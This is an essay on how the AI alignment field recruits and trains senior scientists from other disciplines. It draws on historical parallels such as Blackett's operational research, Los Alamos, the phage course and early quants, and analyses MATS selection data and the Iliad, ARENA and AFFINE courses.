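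Many of his colleagues have drawn other conclusions. One professor anonymously told Coda Story that the announcement was "a dick move". Max Weinreich, a mathematician at the City University of New York, argues that mathematicians should refuse to use AI and should use their intellectual authority to oppose its development. Others have joined the AI industry, but not to work on safety. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and startups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math.

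Ken Ono, a number theorist with an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, joined Axiom. He told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that he was depressed for two months in the summer of 2025, after finding that a language model could discuss research in the areas he knew best. He recovered when he decided that AI could take over the routine part of his work and leave him the creative part. He had several offers and chose a company where he could work with a former student, Carina Hong. His salary is similar to his old one, but he also has shares. Axiom builds tools that check proofs and might one day help verify code written by AI, but AI safety was not his reason for moving.

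Few people in the alignment field approach mathematicians personally. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by a working mathematician, describes senior researchers joining OpenAI without having spent even five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. When the author explained that risk to colleagues in 2025, they stared in disbelief. Now they ask what they should do, and the author has no good answer. About 20 of the author's acquaintances have come to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5 percent after such conversations. The author thinks this works because the acquaintances already trusted the author, and hesitates to try it with near-strangers.

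Readers of the post disagreed about what to offer mathematicians willing to help. One had just made public more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety that language models had generated, and invited mathematicians to collaborate on them. Another thought that many of the field's mathematical problems were either badly defined or too hard. A third doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. The author's more modest aim was to reach mathematicians before they took jobs at AI companies, with recruiting them to alignment as a stretch goal. People recruiting for alignment can speak freely, unlike Oppenheimer, who had to keep his project secret, but they often can't agree on what job they want recruits to do, as he could decide for each person he recruited.

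### Offers to senior scientists

Entry programs have mostly served people early in their careers, who can live on a stipend for a few months. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advertised the Anthropic Residency for people who have much more to give up. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial, and it doesn't require a background in machine learning. Applications closed on 22 November.

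A placement lasts six weeks, three months or six months. Each resident gets an Anthropic mentor, a computing budget, and time and guidance to learn modern machine learning. The company prefers people to come to San Francisco but allows remote work, especially for the shorter placements. It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so even a six-week placement pays at least $40,000. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a copy of the job listing for the British version, gives the pay as £265,000 to £375,000 a year.

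Anthropic had already run a residency for people from other fields, which it was advertising by April 2024. Anthropic's *Resident* offered six to twelve months to grow as a machine-learning researcher. The new program, unlike the earlier one, asks for senior people. Anthropic explains this by saying that machine learning is a young field, and that many of its senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It argues that as AI models become more capable, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more in research, and that senior people in quantitative fields often have that ability already.

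This is plausible, since a newcomer's lack of practice matters less when a model can write the code for an experiment. But the residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so at first they will have limited use for their supposed qualification, which is skill at judging what is worth doing. That judgment also depends on knowing the field. A good geometer has learned over decades which geometry problems are promising, but may have poor taste in alignment problems for a year or two. The pivot penalty is also likely to be largest for a professor six weeks into a distant subject. The short placements are better suited to finding out whether someone wants to move than to getting results.

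The differences in pay between programs are large:

| Program | Meant for | Length | Approximate pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | Newcomers to alignment research | 12 weeks, with possible extension | $1,250 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Engineers and researchers, with no PhD or papers required | 4 months | $3,850 |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | PhDs in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law | 4 months | $5,800–9,600 |
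| Anthropic Residency | Professors, founders and senior engineers | 6 weeks to 6 months | $6,700–9,600 |

The figure for the Anthropic Fellows Program comes from *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have been through it since early 2025, some of them from physics and mathematics. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship has a different purpose from the others. Its fellows are scholars who test and improve how well Claude reasons in their subjects, according to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. Much of this is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A philosopher who wants to work on alignment could easily confuse the two programs.

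MATS has taken a slower approach to experienced people. Its new Residency, which starts in early 2027, includes a "Bridge" track for established academics and industry researchers from neighbouring fields, which MATS suggests a professor might do on sabbatical. Residencies last from 6 to 24 months, depending on the track, which gives residents more time to get past the difficult early stage of a pivot. Residents also pursue their own research agendas, so they can use their experience to choose problems. But MATS has in mind people such as machine-learning professors and policy researchers, who are much closer to alignment than a number theorist is. The Residency will also take at most 30 people a year across its three tracks. For specialists in computer security, cleverhack lists a paid fellowship called M3, which is open to senior professionals.

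### Whether the motive mattered

Much of the movement into finance happened because people were shut out of their own fields, and the refugees were available for the same reason. Conviction was a stronger motive among the physicists who entered biology. It also brought many people to Los Alamos, including refugees who had more reason than most to fear a German bomb. The biologists in operational research had no complaint about biology and went because there was a war on and someone asked them, so neither explanation fits them well.

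People who left because they had lost their opportunities seem to have done work as good as anyone's. Hans Bethe, a refugee, led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, and Bacher, an American who had to be persuaded to leave radar work, led another division. Derman had run out of prospects in physics, while Jim Simons gave up a successful career in mathematics because he wanted to trade, and both succeeded in finance. Because these cases are famous, they can't establish that motive never affects quality, but they show that reluctant or disappointed recruits can be excellent.

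Motive had a clearer effect on the choice of problem. Wilkins could have applied his physics to many things after the war, and he worked on biological molecules because he wanted to. Goldman Sachs gave Derman bond options to price, so his task didn't depend on whether he cared about them. A client that sets the task and checks the result can hire people for their skill and largely ignore why they came, but when researchers choose their own problems, their reasons for coming influence what they work on.

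Alignment organisations can therefore make good use of mathematicians who are worried only about their careers, provided that someone gives them a safety problem and enough supervision. But a mathematician who fears for mathematics has no particular reason to choose safety. Ono's despair led him to a company that builds mathematical AI, and others have gone to the large AI companies for all kinds of work. If Olson's rough estimate of safety staff is anywhere near right, most of the jobs those companies can offer a mathematician are outside safety.

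## How newcomers were chosen

An outsider's record is hard to judge because it is in another subject. A selector can look for experience close to the new problem or for signs of general research ability. The wartime programs were short of people and could seldom insist on relevant experience. MATS had about 18 applicants for every place in the summer of 2026, and it used a formula that favored relevant experience.

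### Blackett's circus

Patrick Blackett's team at Anti-Aircraft Command, known as "Blackett's Circus", had to work out how gunners could use early radar to hit aircraft they couldn't see. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Blackett brought together physiologists, physicists, mathematicians, surveyors and others with scientific training, but no radio specialists. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, also lists an astronomer.

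Blackett mixed disciplines partly because radar research had taken the physicists. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, he also cared less about expertise in any particular field than about finding clever people who understood mathematics, kept an open mind and would question military dogma. His next section, at Coastal Command, was just as mixed. By one member's count, it had eight biologists and physiologists, one of whom studied how oysters reproduce, as well as four mathematicians, three physicists and two astronomers.

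This could work because a physiologist is as used to tracking down a source of error as a physicist is. One of the anti-aircraft team's first jobs was to find out why even well-adjusted radar sets gave aiming errors. The scientists compared the errors with the slope and surface of the ground at each gun site and with the position of nearby metal huts. They found that the surroundings were distorting the signal, and the remedy was to cover the ground around the receiver with wire netting. The Naval Submarine League says the team's work helped cut the number of shells needed to bring down an aircraft from 20,000 to 4,000.

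Blackett's recruits could be new to gunnery because he had plenty of relevant experience himself. He had been a naval gunnery officer in the First World War (International Churchill Society, 2022) and had designed bombsights at the start of the Second (INFORMS, *Patrick M. S. Blackett*).

Newcomers did need to be comfortable with numbers. In a 1941 memorandum, reprinted in the Air Ministry history, Blackett imagines a weapon A that is expected to be 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. This is weak evidence that B is better. If crews used both equally often and A was 50 percent more efficient, A would still get two or fewer of the six successes about 18 percent of the time. Blackett thought that scientists had the training to see this and that officers generally did not.

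American groups recruited more widely, taking on businessmen and lawyers as well as scientists. Philip Morse started late, after other secret projects had already taken many of the best scientists, according to HistoryNet. Two lawyers and four scientists came to Britain in October 1942 to start operational research for the US Eighth Air Force. The officer in charge, John Harlan, later became a Supreme Court justice. The argument for lawyers was that someone who had worked successfully with experts could master a new problem quickly and prepare a case.

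The Air Ministry's postwar history concluded that engineers and physicists had been the most successful recruits, which suggests that a recruit's discipline mattered more than the stories about oysters imply. It also concluded that some scientists never grasped what operational research was. A good worker needed some scientific or numerical training, the ability to reason from evidence, a practical outlook, imagination, and a knack for getting other people to cooperate, but not academic eminence. The history gives no figures for these conclusions, and it relied mainly on accounts from the sections themselves, several of which had radar engineers in charge.

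A selector who insisted on the last of those requirements, tact, might have turned away Cecil Gordon, the geneticist whose reorganisation of aircraft maintenance was one of the field's best results. A colleague remembered his "abrasive personality", and one officer called him marvellously efficient but "no gentleman".

The history also criticizes the RAF for doing too little to recruit academically qualified airmen who had finished their flying tours. The sections evidently wanted both scientific ability and relevant experience, but they settled for ability because few people had both.

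### Personal recommendation at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer filled much of Los Alamos with people he or his senior colleagues already knew. Sometimes a whole group joined at once. Robert Wilson's team at Princeton had been working on a way to separate uranium, and when the government dropped the method, most of the team moved to Los Alamos, including Richard Feynman, who was 24 and had just finished his doctorate.

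Recommendation could also bring in someone whose record looked irrelevant. Stanislaw Ulam was a pure mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who had published a lot of set theory but nothing about bombs. He asked his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who was advising the laboratory, about war work, and Hans Bethe later invited him to join. Ulam later helped invent the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling to estimate quantities too hard to calculate directly, and made a central contribution to the design of the hydrogen bomb.

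Von Neumann knew both Ulam and the laboratory's problems, so he could judge whether Ulam would be useful there. This may be why, in the study of doctoral admissions, a recommendation from someone in the new discipline seemed to remove most of the penalty for switching. But relying on recommendations doesn't help an able person who knows nobody inside. A recommendation is also mainly evidence of ability rather than trustworthiness. Rudolf Peierls brought Klaus Fuchs into the British bomb project because he rightly judged him a capable theoretical physicist, but Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

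### Scientists without a background in finance

Emanuel Derman had never worked in finance when Goldman Sachs hired him, but banks that recruited physicists like him were looking for fairly specific skills. A doctorate in theoretical physics was good evidence that a candidate could handle the mathematics of option pricing, and many candidates could also program. The bank could teach them the rest at the trading desk, including how bonds work and what traders want to know.

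Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known case of hiring for general scientific ability, but many of its recruits had skills that suited the work very well. Leonard Baum, an early colleague who had worked with Simons at a code-breaking institute, helped invent a method for inferring a hidden process from a sequence of noisy observations. In 1993 Renaissance hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer from IBM, where they had used related statistical methods to turn recorded speech into text. Market prices are also a noisy sequence that may contain a pattern. The three men had no background in finance, but they had spent years on problems that were similar in the way that mattered to Simons.

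Finance firms could also afford to guess wrong, since they could dismiss anyone whose models lost money. How often they did so is unknown.

### The MATS formula

A set of 31 analyses of applications to MATS (2026), an alignment research fellowship, shows in unusual detail how an entry program chooses people. The overview, dated 10 May 2026, has no named author, and the analyses are on a separate site from MATS's own. They draw on application records and mentors' evaluations, so they appear to be internal working documents rather than an official account.

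About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. A language model first screened out those who clearly fell short, then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. About 600 people advanced to a final stage, where they applied to particular mentor streams and each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. In earlier cohorts, the streams reviewed applications from the start.

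The empirical track, for people who want to run experiments on AI models, used this formula:

*Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

Relevance is 1.0 for someone whose experience directly matches the streams they chose, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Technical execution is 50 percent machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics.

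Suppose three applicants would each get 8 out of 10 for everything before the adjustment for relevance.

| Experience | Points from research skills | Points from everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Adjacent | 3.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Distant | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

The discount is so steep that the distant applicant would need a 10 for everything, including soft skills, to match the direct applicant, who scored 8 throughout. Ulam would have scored badly under this scheme. Mathematics makes up only 7 percent of the total, so a mathematician who raised that mark from 8 to 10 would gain 0.14 points.

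He had other routes in. The formula covered only MATS's empirical track, and MATS also has a theory track. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three special pathways that let people reach the final stage without the required score. Outside MATS, the Iliad Intensive, a course in mathematical approaches to alignment, selects for mathematical strength.

There is a good case for some discount, because a MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks and a newcomer from a distant field could spend most of that time learning the basics. Blackett's recruits could stay for years, and a bank's quants for a whole career. But a discount that makes sense for a twelve-week program could be much too large for a two-year residency.

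### What MATS checked

Staff set the weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* later compared the scores of 480 final-stage applicants with the streams' decisions. At least one stream had ranked 65 of them. The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

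The formula scored 0.674, and giving all five components equal weight did just as well, at 0.675. Fitting the weights to the mentors' choices raised this to 0.710, an improvement small enough to be chance. In the fitted weights, mathematics rose from 7 percent to 23 percent, while machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5 percent to zero. The mentors may have given mathematics more weight than the formula did, but 65 successful applicants are too few to be sure.

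Streams also valued different skills. Those in interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models, gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. A single formula has to compromise between these priorities.

The same analysis calls the relevance multipliers "essentially optimal" because the best alternative it tested improved the AUC by less than 0.01. That claim is too strong. The analysis tested only values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it never tried a mild discount or none. It also checked the multipliers against whom mentors ranked rather than how well anyone later performed, so if mentors underrate outsiders, multipliers that undervalue their experience will look accurate.

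The mentors also mostly saw people who had already passed the formula's cut. Across everyone who applied to the empirical track, the score has an AUC of 0.82, but MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes most of this to that cut, because applicants the formula had removed usually had no chance of being on a mentor's list.

Tests of skill have not clearly improved on the formula. About 394 applicants took a test of research taste, meaning judgment about research. Adding the first part of the test to the formula raised the AUC by about 0.05. This was the largest gain from any extra signal in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but the range of uncertainty just included zero. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that the formula did not predict the results of a separate work test that 87 applicants took. These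 applicants had already done well, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

### Admission and performance

Earlier cohorts offer a better test, because mentors rated the fellows during the program on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS had also given applicants a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the coding scores with both admission decisions and the later ratings.

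| Cohort | How well the coding test predicted admission (AUC) | Correlation with mentor ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher than the others. In all three cohorts, they scored slightly lower for commitment to the mission. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

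That is reasonable for choosing among strong candidates, but the results don't show that coding ability is irrelevant. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and those with weak coding scores probably got in because of other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding ability. A low minimum coding score might still keep out people who couldn't do the work.

Other information in the applications predicted mentor ratings only somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks. Together these explain 8 percent of the variation in mentor ratings in cohort 7, 34 percent in cohort 8 and 26 percent in cohort 9. The analysis reports less than 25 percent in every cohort, but its own figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher. The figures may also be too high, since a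 model with several variables and only 55 to 67 fellows can fit some of the noise.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of research. Mentors' marks on the four qualities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that a good overall impression lifted all of them. The ratings may also favour insiders, who already know about AI safety when they arrive.

One result points the other way, in favor of outsiders, but the evidence for it is weak. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of the fellows in cohort 9 by type of referee. Fellows with an academic referee from a scientific or technical field other than AI averaged 7.90, while those with an academic referee from AI or machine learning averaged 7.18. Only nine people were in the first group, against 40 in the second. If two of the nine had scored 6 instead of 9, their average would have been about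 7.2 and the gap would almost have vanished. The analysis also compared seven kinds of referee, and with so many small groups, one is likely to come out well ahead by luck. Each fellow had two referees, so some may be in both groups, and a fellow with a physics referee isn't necessarily a physicist.

Stricter selection could produce the same gap. Suppose applicants from AI and from other fields have the same range of abilities, spread evenly from 0 to 10. If a program admits AI applicants above 6 and outsiders above 7, the admitted AI applicants will average 8 and the admitted outsiders 8.5. The outsiders average higher only because the program turned away more of them. Cohort 9 came before the formula, but its reviewers may well have been stricter with applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds.

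Oppenheimer relied on people he trusted, and in 2026 recommendations from AI safety organisations were similarly the strongest kind of reference for getting ranked. In cohort 9, fellows with such a recommendation averaged 7.65, compared with 7.31 for those without one. But the recommendation added no information once the analysis accounted for the reviewers' marks.

To find out whether the discount for distant experience is too large, MATS would need to compare the outsiders and insiders who only just got in. If those outsiders do better than those insiders, the program is rejecting outsiders who would have done better than some of the insiders it accepts. The summer 2026 cohort had no mentor ratings when the analysis appeared, but its fellowship has since ended, so MATS may now have enough data to start. It could learn more by admitting a few applicants with distant experience whom the formula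 would reject and seeing how they do.

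## Short courses and shared materials

Los Alamos gave its first arrivals five lectures. The phage course lasted three weeks, and the alignment courses of 2026 last about a month. Nobody can teach a whole discipline in that time, so the organizers had to leave most of it out.

### Five lectures at Los Alamos

Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist and Oppenheimer's assistant, lectured to about 50 people in April 1943, with carpenters and plumbers still at work nearby. He began by stating the goal, "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb" powered by nuclear fission. Seidel's *New weapons Laboratory gives birth to the "gadget"* recounts that Oppenheimer sent up a note asking him to say "gadget" instead of "bomb", in case the workmen overheard.

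According to the Linda Hall Library, only a few people in the room had known why they were there, though the nuclear physicists had probably guessed. Spivey (2023), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, quotes John Lestone, a current laboratory scientist, as saying that Oppenheimer believed in the free exchange of information and that people are more inspired when they know what they are working on.

Serber then summarised what physicists knew, mostly from a conference at Berkeley the previous summer and nine months of work at several universities. He finished with what they still had to find out. They needed to measure how neutrons behave in various materials, and to find ways of measuring how much material would sustain a chain reaction and how fast the reaction would go. They also had an engineering problem that required weapons experts the laboratory didn't yet have. This list made it clear that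 they would need chemists, metallurgists and engineers, though Oppenheimer had once thought a small group of physicists might be enough.

Serber mostly left out the derivations because the experimental groups were in a hurry to start. Physics Today's *Revisiting the Los Alamos Primer* says his results often seem to come out of thin air. Many listeners could have filled in the missing steps, since most of the mathematics and physics is now undergraduate level. Each evening Serber and the physicist Edward Condon wrote up the day's lecture. Their notes became the *Los Alamos Primer*, a 24-page report that the laboratory gave to scientists who arrived later.

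The *Primer* contained mistakes. Serber overlooked the fireball, which later caused 20 to 30 percent of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also treated one way of setting off the bomb as the main plan and put the others aside. Because of measurements of the kind he had asked for, the laboratory had to switch the plutonium bomb to one of the other methods, the one that needed Kistiakowsky's explosives.

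### The phage treaty

Phage researchers had trouble comparing their results, because until 1944 most of them worked with viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one laboratory reported that its phage burst a bacterium after 15 minutes and another reported 40, nobody could tell whether the viruses differed, the bacteria differed, or one of the scientists had made a mistake.

Delbrück therefore negotiated what became known as the "phage treaty". Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Any laboratory could then repeat another's experiment and expect the same numbers. This probably helped newcomers most, because they could check their technique by repeating a measurement that an experienced researcher had already made.

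Joseph Reynolds, an assistant on the first phage course, bred bacteria that resisted all seven phages by exposing them to one phage after another and keeping the survivors. Two researchers at the neighbouring Carnegie laboratory had already measured how often resistance to each phage arose in the original strain. Reynolds used the same strain and phages, so he could compare his results with theirs at each step, and the frequencies seemed to agree.

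The agreement also narrowed what people studied. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's annual report *CSHL AR 1945* (1945) describes a researcher's attempt that summer to work with a "difficult" virus from a faecal sample. If the nutrient jelly was slightly too thin, the virus showed up only when the jelly contained twice the usual amount of broth, and it was very hard to grow in liquid. It did not seem closely related to any of the seven. Researchers collecting viruses under standard conditions would probably have thrown it out early on.

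### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück first taught the phage course from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Students worked in the laboratory for half a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and spent half a day on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays working out what their results meant. According to the course outline, applicants were to plan no other work.

The course required no knowledge of biology. Applicants had to take an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. Physicists would have found the test easier than many biologists did.

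Students could use the mathematics immediately to count phages. A phage is too small to see with an ordinary microscope, but on a plate covered with bacteria, each phage produces a clear spot, called a plaque, where it and its descendants have killed the bacteria. If a student dilutes a stock 100-million-fold, spreads one millilitre on a plate and counts 120 plaques, the stock held about 12 billion phages per millilitre.

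The calculations involve exponentials because phages hit bacteria at random. If there are *m* phages per bacterium on average, a fraction *e*⁻ᵐ of the bacteria escape infection. With one phage per bacterium, 37 percent escape, 37 percent get exactly one phage and 26 percent get more. A student who wants to study single infections therefore needs far more bacteria than phages. At one phage for every ten bacteria, about 95 percent of the infected bacteria have just one phage.

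On the first day, students grew and counted phage and tried to isolate a new one from faecal material. They also began selecting bacteria resistant to phage, whose origin Luria and Delbrück had explained in 1943. By the fifth session they were measuring how long a phage takes to multiply and how many new phages come out of each bacterium. The last session was on "mutual exclusion", in which one phage shuts out another that has infected the same cell. The subject was so young that three weeks of half-days could take students from growing their first phage to current research on questions nobody had answered.

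Six people took the first course, including a professor of bacteriology and two chemists from the University of Illinois. There were twelve the next year and fifteen in 1947, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL AR 1947* (1947). The fifteen included Leo Szilard, the 49-year-old physicist who had helped warn Roosevelt about the bomb, Aaron Novick, from Argonne National Laboratory, and Philip Morrison, a Cornell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos.

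Szilard and Novick had only just learned the methods when they ran a modest experiment on heredity that same summer. They infected bacteria with two different phages at once and got back both originals plus two new combinations of their traits. They wanted to know whether one phage lost a trait when the other gained it, but they had too little data to tell.

About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Some might have done so anyway, since they had chosen to come and a few were already bacteriologists. The course also produced its own teachers, such as Mark Adams, who took it in 1946 and then taught it almost every summer. His 1950 review of phage methods later became an appendix to his textbook. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*,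 Maloy (2024) credits the combination of hands-on teaching and printed manuals with spreading the methods to laboratories around the world.

Another reason the courses succeeded, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL AR 1968* (1968), is that students "learned what was important to do" and went home to do it. The report also raises the question of whether the courses were still worthwhile now that the subject had matured, or whether the laboratory should try something more avant-garde.

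### Finance before the textbooks

The first quants had nothing like the *Primer* or the phage course. Emanuel Derman told Caravanos (2005), in *Bringing a Scientific Perspective to Wall Street*, that in the early 1980s there were virtually no textbooks and no degrees, and everybody was self-taught. He thought it was good to get in early, because "you could make a contribution with much less skill and talent". Twenty years later the mathematics was so complicated that doing anything new was much harder.

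Textbooks and degree programs appeared once the field had settled knowledge to teach. John Hull's standard textbook on options and futures came out at the end of the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon University started a master's degree in computational finance in 1994. By 2005 Derman was directing Columbia University's program in financial engineering. Students could now learn in a year or two what Derman's generation had picked up on the job. Because all the other applicants could get the same training, a physicist who arrived knowing only physics had lost much of the old advantage.

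Derman was recalling his own early days after he had become successful, and he may be modest about the skill it took. But his remark fits the phage course. When a field is new, people have little to learn before they can do original research, so a short course, or even none, can be enough.

Alignment is new enough that researchers still disagree about its basic concepts, as early quants and phage workers disagreed about theirs. But anyone who wants to run experiments on a modern AI model must first learn a good deal of machine learning, a large and mature subject. The three courses below handle this differently.

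### Three alignment courses

**The Iliad Intensive** is a four-week course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad, the organisation behind it, describes it as like ARENA but with "more math and less coding". Each of the 20 days has its own topic and about 6.5 hours of learning, for a total of roughly 130 hours.

Some topics concern how neural networks learn, such as singular learning theory, which studies what happens when many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour. Other topics concern idealised agents or the limits of safety methods. On the day about debate, students prove results about how far a limited judge can check powerful AI systems by listening to two of them argue. Only one day covers machine-learning engineering. On the day about reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards,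 students in April could either prove the main theorems or program simple examples.

Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026. An organiser told one prospective applicant that their few undergraduate mathematics courses and some self-study would probably have been enough, though the standard may have risen since. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes a faster three-week version of the course, held in Berkeley in August. Iliad has published the April materials, to which about 20 people contributed. It says participants liked the course overall, but the teaching was uneven and some participants doubted the choice of topics. It gives no measurements of what they learned.

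**ARENA** trains engineers. Its course in May and June 2026 had an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and are inclined to do), and a final week for projects. On a normal day, participants attend a morning lecture and then program in pairs. An algorithm uses daily feedback to match people with partners they work well with.

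There were 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. ARENA selects for programming ability, through a coding test and interviews, and for how likely someone is to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. Twelve of the 26 had or were working toward a doctorate, and their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight already had some experience in AI safety. Participants rated their own ability from 1 to 10 before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone:

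| One week of teaching on | Before | After | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

These are large gains in confidence, but nobody tested the participants at the end or compared them with similar people who had studied alone. Several said that they or others got through only about half of the interpretability material. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than speed. Six people had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had their offers before it began.

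**AFFINE** held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a chateau in the Czech countryside. Most of the 30 participants had a scientific or technical background, and the organisers particularly wanted people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. They planned for about eight hours a day on weekdays. The aim was to understand the hardest parts of the alignment problem, and the organisers asked participants not to try to produce research.

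Participants learned largely from each other, using an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with one another. Mentors also gave talks and workshops. According to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), participants at first refused to believe that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One attendee recalls that halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop producing so much presentable work.

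In a survey a month later, participants gave the seminar high scores, including 8.6 out of 10 for its effect on how they understood the problem. The organisers say the numbers don't matter, and they are right that such ratings are weak evidence of better understanding, because someone who had confidently adopted a mistaken picture of alignment would also give a high score.

### When AI models write the code

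A course that teaches people to program experiments may be teaching a skill they no longer need. AFFINE's organisers argue that AI models are improving fastest at well-specified problems with easily checked answers, such as coding and technical mathematics. They expect people to be most useful at finding the right questions, so they teach that. Their evidence is mostly personal experience, including alignment researcher Abram Demski's report that a recent Claude model had passed "some sort of tipping point" in helping him make progress.

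In ARENA's surveys, participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn interpretability on their own fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then to 2.4 over three successive courses. AI tutors and coding tools may not explain the drop, because better tools should have lowered the estimates for other subjects too. Between the last two courses, the first of which ARENA ran in January and February 2026, the estimate for neural network fundamentals rose from 1.6 weeks to 2.6, the one for reinforcement learning rose slightly, and the total barely changed, from 9.4 weeks to 9.6. The last group also had fewer professional software engineers than the one before it, so the two sets of estimates are hard to compare.

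Participants' requests for new material are more informative. One of the most frequent was for guidance on working with AI coding agents. Some participants also wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good or bad, including what to compare a result with and how to tell whether a difference is statistically significant. An AI model can write an evaluation in minutes, but someone has to notice if it measures the wrong thing. The phage course spent every second day on this sort of judgment.

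Courses still have reason to teach programming. AFFINE's organisers point out that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you can't do yourself, and this applies to code as much as to philosophy. One ARENA participant spent a day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch and felt they had learned months of work in hours. Someone who has done this is more likely to notice when an AI agent's experiment has gone wrong. Courses could reasonably spend less time on fluency in programming tools and keep the exercises that show how a model works. No course has yet published a comparison that would show whether this is the right balance.

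### Passing on the field's mistakes

Outsiders are valuable partly because they don't share a field's assumptions, and a course may remove that advantage in its first week. AFFINE's organisers make a similar complaint about other entry programs. Funders and employers reward presentable results, and most programs want them within months. The organisers argue that the only reliable way to produce such results in an unsettled field is to accept somebody else's framing of the problem before you have had time to doubt it. People who might have done foundational work then end up on easier, less important problems.

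The usual reply is that untaught newcomers are not very original either. johnswentworth (2022) estimates in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a background in theory tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what humans want from their behaviour. In his experience, most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He thought a summer of training had saved his students about three of those years, mainly by making them look for flaws in their own plans and argue with each other.

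He calls these figures subjective and tentative, and the case depends on the ideas being bad. One reader objected that using AI to help with alignment is a set of reasonable research topics, even if it isn't yet a solution. The field has since moved somewhat toward that view. A course in 2022 that taught people to drop the idea might have discouraged them from doing useful work.

In one of Wentworth's exercises, students practised predicting what he or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, would say about a plan. Another reader feared that this would make students start thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth answered that he had chosen the exercise to keep the students' views separate from his own. When he disagreed with students, they sometimes told him that they had predicted his objection and still held their own view.

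AFFINE also has its own assumptions. Its organisers eventually told participants outright that they were there for "ambitious, holistic theory work" and not for anything empirical. This frames alignment as much as a week of interpretability exercises does, and a newcomer is no better able to question it.

Publishing the materials helps because people outside the course can object to them. Iliad's announcement included a standard argument about rational agents. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead it through trades that leave it worse off, so an agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. A reader replied that this conclusion is contested and that the announcement should have cited the best-known criticism. Students who heard the argument only in a lecture might have taken it as settled.

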